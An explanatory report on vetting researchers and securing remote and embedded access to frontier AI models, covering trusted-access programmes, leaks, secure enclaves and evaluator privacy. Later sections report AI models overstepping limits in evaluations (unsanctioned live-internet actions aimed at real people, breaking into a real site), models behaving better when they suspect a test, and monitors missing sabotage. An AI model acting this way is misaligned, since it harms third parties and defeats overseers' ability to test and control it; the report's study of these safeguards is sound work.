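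A pseudonym takes no effort to create, but a good reputation under one takes years to build. Lasting pseudonyms let a group judge people by their conduct without knowing their legal names, and Nealon points out that contributors often have legitimate reasons to use them. An impostor has to put in a little extra effort to keep the character consistent. Jia Tan slipped at least twice, once using a slightly different full name and once a different email address, but it made no difference. Running several convincing characters takes more work because each needs its own history. Kumar and Ens had no history, and a project can easily guard against such accounts by giving little weight to demands from people who have never contributed.

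The threat of exclusion deters betrayal when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the value of staying in the group, is greater than the gain from betraying it. If a group can trace only one leak in ten, membership has to be worth more than ten times as much as the leak. Membership may well be worth that much to a Linux distributor that depends on early warnings, or to a researcher whose career depends on colleagues. An impostor who always planned to leave after one betrayal loses only a false identity. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account and, for a few days, that of Collin, the honest maintainer, who arguably had more to lose. Identity checks are partly meant to fix this by making a real person face the consequences.

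### Remote mentorship programmes

Remote AI safety programmes mostly select for competence and commitment. SPAR's mentors choose their own participants from written applications and usually meet them online every week. AI Safety Camp's organisers choose project leaders, who then interview applicants and pick their teams. Applicants describe earlier work and often answer questions about the project or complete a small task. Mentors then learn from regular meetings whether someone does what they promised. They learn much less about a participant's discretion, because few beginners have handled anything confidential.

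This level of trust is usually enough because the participants don't need to see anything secret. A typical project uses open-weight models, published datasets and commercial interfaces available to any customer, and it ends with a public report or talk. A mentor who picks the wrong person mainly wastes time. A mentor who works for an AI company can advise on a project like this, but would need the company's permission to share its unreleased models or code.

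Sharing secrets with a whole cohort at the start would be unwise even if everyone signed an NDA, because anyone who dropped out would still know them. In EleutherAI's 2025 summer programme, 43 of the 142 people dropped out. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, telling all 142 would give a 76% chance of at least one leak, while waiting until the end and telling only five would reduce it to about 5%.

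A programme could therefore treat the public project as a trial and let a mentor invite one or two participants to work on something confidential afterwards. Three months is long enough to find out who is skilled and reliable, but it doesn't rule out bad intentions. Jia Tan was a skilled and reliable contributor to XZ Utils for more than two years before adding a backdoor to it.

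## Vetting strangers for restricted access

A mentor can get to know one participant over three months, but a company with thousands of applicants doesn't have time for that. It instead uses formal vetting, which requires applicants to provide documents, answer questions and sign terms before they get access. AI companies now rely on this vetting for trusted-access programmes, which give approved users model capabilities that other users can't access.

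### What each step is for

Vetting usually starts with proof of identity, so that a banned user can't return under a new name. Individuals who apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. But an ID check reveals little about a person's intentions, and a thief may later take over an honest member's account. To guard against such takeovers, OpenAI also requires individual members to have a physical security key, whose login credential nobody can copy to another device.

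An affiliation means that someone else knows the applicant and can discipline them. Checking it mainly guards against a lone impostor with a plausible story. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear and biological risk non-profit, suggests checking for an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. An email address is weak evidence, since many universities give one to every student and attackers can steal one.

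Asking applicants for a stated purpose guards against genuine experts who want more access than their work requires. A liar can invent a good project, but the company can then compare the description with what the person does. For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello also propose that developers check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the applicant's plans.

A company running a background check looks for things the applicant hid, such as a fraud conviction or an invented employer. The check finds only what somebody has recorded, so a first-time offender passes. Carter and Butchello suggest looking at publications and conference appearances, but don't propose checking criminal records. They also note that companies selling synthetic DNA often ask more of customers who order dangerous sequences, including signed approval from a biosafety officer.

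Contracts work best on people who mean no harm but might lend their access to a friend. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require an organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They also require the organisation to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses its login details in breach of the terms, but neither requirement would deter a foreign intelligence service.

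Monitoring is the main defence against someone who passes every earlier step and then misuses the model, or who takes over a legitimate user's account. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that even counting a user's queries would help flag unusual behaviour. Monitoring works only while the model stays on a server that the developer or a trusted host controls.

Expiry deals with job changes, forgotten accounts and outdated checks. Access can end on a fixed date or when a condition is no longer met. An individual who turns off the required account security can lose access to OpenAI's programme, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply.

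### How much a check achieves

Suppose that 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and that a check passes 95% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones. Out of 100,000 applicants, 10 of the 100 malicious ones get in, along with 94,905 honest people, so about 1 in 9,500 of those admitted is malicious. A patient adversary with real qualifications and a clean record might pass 90% of the time. If all 100 malicious applicants are like that, 90 get in, or about 1 in 1,050 of those admitted.

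| Check | Malicious share of those admitted | Chance of at least one among 300 members | Chance of at least one among 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 26% | Over 99% |
| Passes 10% of malicious applicants | 1 in 9,500 | 3% | 65% |
| Passes 90% of malicious applicants | 1 in 1,050 | 25% | Over 99% |

These inputs are invented, but they show why a check that works well against opportunists may be almost worthless against a patient adversary. In both cases, the check turns away 4,995 honest applicants, which is about 55 for each opportunist it stops, or about 500 for each patient adversary.

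A second check, like a second voucher, helps most if it depends on different evidence. Two independent checks with the original pass rates would leave about 1 malicious member in 90,000, though they would reject nearly 10% of honest applicants. But a stolen identity that gets through an ID check may also get through a background check, because both rely on records about the same real person. Repeated attempts weaken any check. An adversary who has a 10% chance each time and can apply under ten names has a 65% chance of getting in at least once, so it is worth verifying applicants' identities even though this doesn't show their motives.

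The size of a programme matters as much as the accuracy of its vetting. Anthropic expected in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. If 1 in 9,500 members were malicious, a programme of 100,000 would contain about ten malicious members. The organiser of a programme that large has to assume that it has admitted some, and limit what any one member can do.

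Honest members can also leak information by mistake, and screening for bad intentions doesn't reduce that risk. At the 0.1% risk per person used earlier, an accidental leak among 300 members is about as likely as having a patient adversary among them. Training and well-designed systems make accidental leaks less likely.

### Trusted-access programmes in 2026

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 because it often couldn't judge a request from its wording alone. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code might want to fix them or exploit them. Checking who is asking gives the company some evidence that the prompt doesn't contain. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make a similar case for AI tools that design proteins. They argue that filters work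 badly for these tools because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose three tiers of checks on users, modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering.

In April OpenAI added tiers to its cybersecurity programme for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August the programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking fixes. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced work such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. Using the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

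SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports a large difference between the tiers in OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2%, and the specialised model in the Red tier 95%. Blue scored low partly because OpenAI intends it for more routine tasks. But an individual who passed every available check gained almost nothing on the advanced ones. Blue membership also reduces refusals on some GPT-6 models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest top model.

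Anthropic began with organisations instead of individuals. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and extended the project to about 150 more in June, provided they met its security requirements. It chose partners largely for what they protect. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but a partner's importance doesn't guarantee that all its staff are trustworthy. By early June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and the company had not yet launched a formal programme for Mythos 5.

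Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) set out three tiers that security professionals can apply for. The company's public models still block most security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions a parallel programme for life scientists.

OpenAI's biology programmes admit organisations. Trusted Access for Biology Research requires a verifiable affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its terms also cover controls against insiders, such as regular access reviews and a named person who watches for misuse, so the organisation does much of the vetting itself. The narrower *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that already have a service agreement. Its members get more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

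NTI's framework links the strictness of vetting to how much of the tool a user receives. Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four risk levels. A general protein sequence model that nobody has tested in a laboratory might be level 2. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments would be level 4.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an online interface |
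|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Those users, if they also have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Those users, if they also have a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, affiliated users with a reason to use the tool |

People who query a tool through an interface therefore face lighter checks than people who download it, because the host can monitor their queries and cut off their access. An interface also helps scientists who lack the computers or programming skills to run the model themselves. The framework draws on interviews and a workshop with developers and biosecurity experts, not on trials with impostors, so it provides no measured pass rates for the calculation above. It is probably more useful for ranking precautions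 than for estimating how much safety each one adds.

### Three failures

Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after approved researchers got the weights, and it isn't publicly known whether one of them or an impostor was responsible. Better vetting would have lowered the risk, but perhaps not by enough. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, a leak would have been 99% likely. Vetting that cut each person's risk tenfold would still have left a 39% chance. Meeting the researchers first would have made little difference, because a person can copy a file just as easily after a friendly meeting. Meta could have prevented this particular leak by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers query or adjust the model there, though this would have somewhat limited what they could study.

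Anthropic kept Mythos Preview on controlled systems, but a Discord group still gained access. The group used the login details of a member who works for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It said it got in on 7 April (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026), and it was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) appeared. The users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They seem to have used the model only for harmless tasks, and Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

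Stricter checks on the Glasswing partners wouldn't have helped, because the group came in through a different company. An identity check wouldn't have stopped the contractor's employee, who was apparently a real person with a real job. A background check might have found nothing, and colleagues could have met this person every day without learning about the Discord group. The weak points were what the login gave access to and how long the misuse lasted. Anthropic may have noticed the intruders before Bloomberg asked, but its statement said only that it was investigating a report.

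Making contractors work in a guarded office would probably have kept the rest of the group out. A login restricted to an approved device might also have worked, without requiring anyone to relocate. OpenAI now requires something similar for GPT-6 Cyber, which organisations can access through the API only from approved IP addresses. Even with such restrictions, an employee could run a friend's prompts and pass on the answers.

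The best argument for meeting applicants in person is that companies have hired remote workers under false identities. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, said in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant used a real American's stolen identity and an AI-altered photograph, passed a background check and appeared in four video interviews. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the laptop it had sent began loading malicious software, and its security team isolated the machine within about half an hour. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept many of the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers abroad appeared to be logging in from the United States.

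KnowBe4's background check confirmed that the American existed and had a clean record, but not that the applicant was that American. If KnowBe4 had required new staff to collect their laptops in person and show ID, this applicant would have had to travel to the United States or send a convincing stand-in. A single appointment at a notary's office near the address on the application would have been enough. The case supports checking people once in person, but not moving them all into one building. A government that can recruit someone with genuine papers would still get past this check.

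### Who is shut out

Independent researchers have the fewest ways to get access. They can apply for Daybreak Blue, but not for Red or for OpenAI's biology programmes for institutions, however good their published work is. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge the evidence.

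Applicants who fail an identity check may not learn why, because OpenAI's support staff can't give details of the result or overrule it. Daybreak also isn't available in every region. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of success. An independent appeal, like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for suspended accounts, would help.

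Pseudonymous researchers can't pass a government ID check without revealing their identity to at least the company. Some have good reasons to refuse. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that scientists might withhold identifying details because they fear their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Foreign researchers can lose access even after passing every check. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended both models for all customers to ensure compliance, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers of Mythos, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their access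 to the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 US companies and institutions use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). ENISA was already a known institution, so better evidence of trustworthiness wouldn't have protected its access.

Many of the others could gain access through sponsorship by an institution. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform built around a common funder or research goal could treat membership, collaboration or sponsorship within that community as evidence of legitimacy. The sponsor would often know more about an applicant than a form could capture, especially if the two had already worked together on something unpublished. It would also have a reason to be careful if it could lose its own access over a leak,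 much as members of the Linux distributors' lists vouch for their own people.

OpenAI currently forbids Daybreak organisations to extend access to external users, so a university couldn't lend its account to an independent researcher. It would have to take the person on, perhaps as a visiting fellow, and add them to its own approved workspace. Under terms like those for biology, it would also be liable for what the fellow did. A large university could probably bear that risk, but a small non-profit might reasonably refuse unless a funder agreed to share the cost.

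A sponsor could help pseudonymous researchers by checking their ID itself and telling the company only that it had done so. The company could hold the sponsor responsible, and the sponsor could agree to reveal the researcher's name if the researcher broke the terms. This protects the researcher from the company and the public, but not from a careless or hostile sponsor. It also wouldn't satisfy a law that required the company to know each user's nationality.

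Published criteria would at least show researchers abroad what they need to prove. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants clear, objective criteria set in advance for its own AI system, so that responsible users anywhere can get access. OpenAI has moved in this direction with a programme for defences against biological threats. It sponsors access to its life-science model GPT-Rosalind and welcomes qualified applicants from any country, including academic and non-profit teams, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

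But most of these schemes are for people who secure software or do biology, and alignment researchers may fit none of them. Daybreak covers security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Someone studying how refusals work who wants a version of a model without safety training has no obvious tier to apply for. In June, though, Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it would prioritise as Glasswing grew. A separate tier for alignment research could require a published record and a sponsor, and give access only to the model versions the project needs.

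## Technical means of working remotely on closed models

After approving a researcher, a developer still has to decide what access to give. Meta gave approved researchers LLaMA's weights. Under structured access, researchers instead study a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights, so a mistake in vetting does the developer less harm.

### How structured access works

In the simplest case, the researcher sends a prompt, the developer's server runs the model, and the answer comes back. Studying a model's internals takes more than prompts, so the researcher sends code:

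1. The researcher writes code that reads or changes the network at particular points, usually after trying it on a small open-weight model.
2. The developer checks the code and runs it alongside the model on its own servers.
3. Intermediate results, such as activations, stay on those servers.
4. A filter compares the final results with agreed rules and returns only what they permit.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call access "de facto white-box" when a researcher can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. They point to NNsight, a software library for writing the code for such processes, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service that runs this code on large models. Because the service hosts open-weight models, it shows that the method is practical, but not that it can keep a closed model's parameters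 confidential.

### One experiment through the interface

Suppose an outside researcher wants to know whether a closed model behaves better when it suspects a test. They write 200 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt looks like a test and the other like ordinary use. Their code records the activations at one layer for every prompt, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = mean(test) − mean(ordinary).

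The result, *v*, is a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents "this looks like a test". The code then gives the model 1,000 new tasks and replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* − α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. If the model misbehaves in 2% of tasks normally and in 9% with the vector subtracted, it was probably behaving better because it suspected a test. The researcher should also try subtracting a random vector of the same length instead, because any large disturbance might make a model behave worse. Only the misbehaviour rates from these three runs have to leave the server.

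The interface makes exploration slow. Interpretability researchers often notice something odd and immediately examine what is next to it. If the developer takes a working day to review each new version of the code, 20 days of access allow at most 20 attempts, while someone with an open-weight model might make that many in an afternoon. Automatic checks would be faster, but they might reject unfamiliar code, which is often the most interesting. Some methods are less affected than others. Tlaie and Farrell list steering vectors among the techniques that need access only to selected layers, while tracing a whole circuit through the network takes much broader access.

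The output rules determine what leaks. Returning *v* would reveal the width of the layer, since *v* has one number per dimension. Returning raw activations would reveal far more. Suppose one step in the network multiplies a list of 8,000 numbers by a fixed matrix *W*. If the researcher collects 8,000 independent inputs as the columns of a matrix *X*, and the matching outputs as *Y*, then *Y* = *WX*, and they can solve for *W* = *YX*⁻¹. About 6,000 words of text would be enough to recover these 64 million model parameters, up to rounding errors. At two bytes per number, the inputs and outputs come to 256 megabytes, so with a limit of one megabyte a day, stealing this one matrix would take more than eight months.

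### The mutual privacy problem

In this arrangement, the developer reads the researcher's code and prompts. This is awkward for evaluators, who have secrets too. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the problem using sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*ₑ be what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and *R*ₘ what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if either *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ or *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ is non-empty, and a mutual privacy problem if both are.

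The model's owner and the evaluator usually both have information they want to keep from each other. The owner wants to hide the weights, architecture and training methods, but the evaluator needs some of this to interpret the results. The evaluator wants to hide the test questions and the scoring. The owner doesn't strictly need those, but it does want to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch the evaluation.

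Evaluators mainly fear that their questions will end up in training data. If a model can answer 40% of a test without having seen the questions, and its training included 30% of them with their answers, it will score about 58%. Even knowing only how the test works can help a developer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only then. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

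Evaluators mostly work through an interface that the developer runs. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no record of queries, but evaluators cannot check this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks, but sending a private task to the developer's server even once makes it less private.

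Evaluators may benefit from letting the developer see their evaluation. After reading an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of this benefit from deeper access to the model, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. An evaluator could also explain the method, share a few sample questions and hide only the questions used in the actual test.

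A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the test, run the test on the model and tell each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary with both the model and the test.

### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its data from the machine's operator. In principle, it could replace the intermediary. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program and on what it may output. The chip loads the program and signs a hash of it with a key built in by the manufacturer, so each side can check that the right program is running. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this chip can decrypt them. The program runs the test and releases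 the score.

Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024. Most queries took less than 7% longer, and the largest model showed almost no slowdown. This partly answers Tlaie and Farrell, who considered enclaves the most promising way to protect a model's data but wrote that nobody knew whether they could handle billions of parameters. However, the largest models run on many chips at once, and the connections between the chips also need protecting.

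Security is the bigger worry. In October 2025 academics demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD server enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. This is a serious problem for an evaluator whose questions are on a computer in the developer's building. Putting the machine in a data centre that neither side controls would help, but both would then have to trust its operator.

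A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that ties it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the answer came from those exact weights. The evaluator can check the proof without learning anything else about the model. This would stop a developer from submitting a safer model than the one it sells, as long as the developer also proved that its customers get the committed version.

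But the developer still sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that two of the main proposals for auditing with such proofs assume that the model's owner can watch the whole audit. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it can't read, could hide the questions, but Tlaie and Farrell describe it as far from ready for modern language models.

| Tool | Hides the model from the evaluator? | Hides the test from the developer? | Shows which model ran? | Cost |
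|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes | Under 7% more time for most queries (2024) |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes | Up to 15 minutes per run for a 13-billion-parameter model (2024) |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Impractical for large language models (2025) |

The figure of 15 minutes per proof comes from zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. At that rate, one machine would need more than ten days to prove the answers to a 1,000-question test. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each answer from a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours to prove. An evaluator could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers. This would catch a developer that swapped models for the whole test but could miss one that swapped them for only a handful of questions.

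None of this seems to have become routine in 2026. In May Hurel and colleagues recommended enclaves as one of the controls for access to weights. In November OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the company, under protocols that included "a secure, on-site environment", according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Controls that work without a room

Most of the taskforce's other controls are ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues sort them by threat and by who is responsible, but sorting them by location shows that few depend on a guarded office.

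| Control | What it does | Does it work at a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Lets each account do only what its test requires | Yes |
| Automatic expiry | Closes accounts when the agreed period ends | Yes |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless by itself | Yes |
| Session logs and review of queries | Reveal distillation and other unusual use | Yes, for anything that passes through the interface |
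| No-export environment | Keeps files on the developer's machines | In part: an evaluator can photograph the screen |
| Contracts | Require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches | In part: the developer can't confirm that every copy is gone |
| Secure handling environment | Keeps sensitive material among approved people and devices | In part: the strictest version is a controlled room |

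A secure room mainly protects against deliberate copying by someone authorized to see the material. Guards can collect phones at the door, which no remote system can do. But many of the threats that Tlaie and Farrell list for remote evaluations are mistakes or outside attacks, such as an access key posted publicly by accident, a phishing email that obtains an evaluator's password, or a security update that nobody installed. Expiry dates on access keys, security keys for logging in and prompt updates deal with these wherever the evaluator works. Tlaie and Farrell still prefer on-site evaluation because it gives full control over access to weights and training data, though in 2025 they thought legal and geopolitical obstacles made it unfeasible for the time being.

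Logging brings back the mutual privacy problem, since a complete log of the session contains the evaluator's test. The two sides could let an automatic monitor read the queries and show the developer only those that break an agreed rule. The evaluator would then have to trust the monitor, which could run in an enclave.

### The evaluation incidents of summer 2026

The threats the taskforce considers mostly involve people extracting something from a model. In July 2026, however, models under test acted outside the test.

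Britain's AISI ran 122 tests of how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the tests, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single test. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

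AISI had opened the connection itself, so this was not an escape. The models had a list of networks they could attack, but no instructions about how to use the wider internet. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the model to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

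The other case involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular meant to keep its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but misconfigured the environment. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular stopped the evaluations and notified those affected.

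Without a properly restricted network, a guarded office would not have prevented either incident. A short trial might also have missed the risk. At AISI's overall rate of ten runs in 122, ten independent runs would show no problem about 43% of the time.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to limit internet access more tightly, to add monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and to design evaluations on the assumption that a model may exceed its task. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access now needs a specific justification.

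An evaluator set these rules for itself. In August, OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its own terms for outside testing, covering isolation, login details, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and how quickly evaluators report incidents. Reporting speed clearly needed attention, since AISI told OpenAI about its incident six days after discovering it. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside safety assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One is that developers should get time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published, which protects the developer and its users but does not help contain a model during a test.

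Stricter containment will probably make remote evaluation harder, especially for small groups. Even with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI needed about two months. A developer could reduce the burden by hosting a ready-made test environment, but evaluators would have to put their tests on its machines.

### Which restrictions the tools can lift

Structured access works best when the secret is a large file and the result is small. The steering experiment above uses a closed model, but the researchers don't have to belong to a closed group or share an office. If the developer agreed in advance that anyone could see the three percentages, the researcher wouldn't need an NDA to receive them. An open group could write the code and discuss the results on a public server, although everyone, including the developer, would then know what the test was.

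The same approach can protect a dangerous dataset. An enclave could mark a model's answers to questions about pathogens and release only the score. This would also work for long answers that hashing can't handle, but only if the marking were automatic, because a human expert would have to read the instructions to judge whether they would work.

For research of that kind, the tools protect the file but not what an evaluator learns from the work. An evaluator who reads a developer's training notes might learn a trick that makes training much cheaper and might fit in one sentence. Neither a data limit of one megabyte a day nor a guard who collects phones at the door would stop the evaluator from remembering that sentence and repeating it to a friend.

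## Work that has moved on site

Outsiders can study a model with remote tools, but some safety evidence is about the company that built it, such as whether its staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm. In autumn 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in embedded assessors, external evaluators who work inside a developer with some of the access its own staff have. It announced four pilots in November, and by early December it was arguing in public with one of the assessors about how much the assessors would see.

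### Why evaluators asked to come inside

Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the version the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

Developers often use their models internally long before release. During that time, a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A test in the week before launch would come too late to prevent either. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it.

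Many risks also depend on the people and systems around the model. A company's monitors may not cover every place where its staff run the model, and an alert does little good if nobody follows it up. An evaluator can't discover either problem by sending prompts.

Apollo's last reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability can pass tests by behaving well only during them. Records of its ordinary work inside the company are harder for it to fake, because it had less reason to suspect a test.

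OpenAI has supplied another reason for on-site work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. To check such a document in time, an outsider has to see evidence from a run that hasn't finished. In a post of 1 October, Apollo Research set out four claims that every safety case must make and argued that evaluators need deep, persistent access to verify them.

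None of these reasons requires the evaluator to work in the developer's building, because the developer can share training records remotely. In June, METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning through an ordinary programming interface. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apollo asked for "employee-equivalent access", which describes what evaluators can see and do. OpenAI's pilots tie that kind of access to working on site.

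### The four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of what each assessor will study.

| Assessor | Question | Main materials |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
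| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating)? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and safety-case documents |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
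| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |

Apollo Research has the largest team. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. That is about two person-years, far more than the week or so that evaluators often get before a launch. The team will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

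Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a shorter pilot. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. Allowing for Christmas and New Year's Day, that is about 28 working days, not much more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues proposed for ordinary black-box testing. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

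In METR's pilot, OpenAI chose the type of evidence and the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within those limits and revise its searches as it learns. That freedom matters when failures are rare. Suppose a run produces a million transcripts, and 50 of them show sabotage that the monitors missed. An assessor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 5% chance of finding at least one. If a well-designed search first narrows the set to 10,000 transcripts that contain 40 of the 50, reading 1,000 of those at random raises the chance to more than 98%. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second study, of the monitors themselves.

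Goodfire specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), and its role is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems during training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states a general policy of accepting no compensation for METR's risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

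### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

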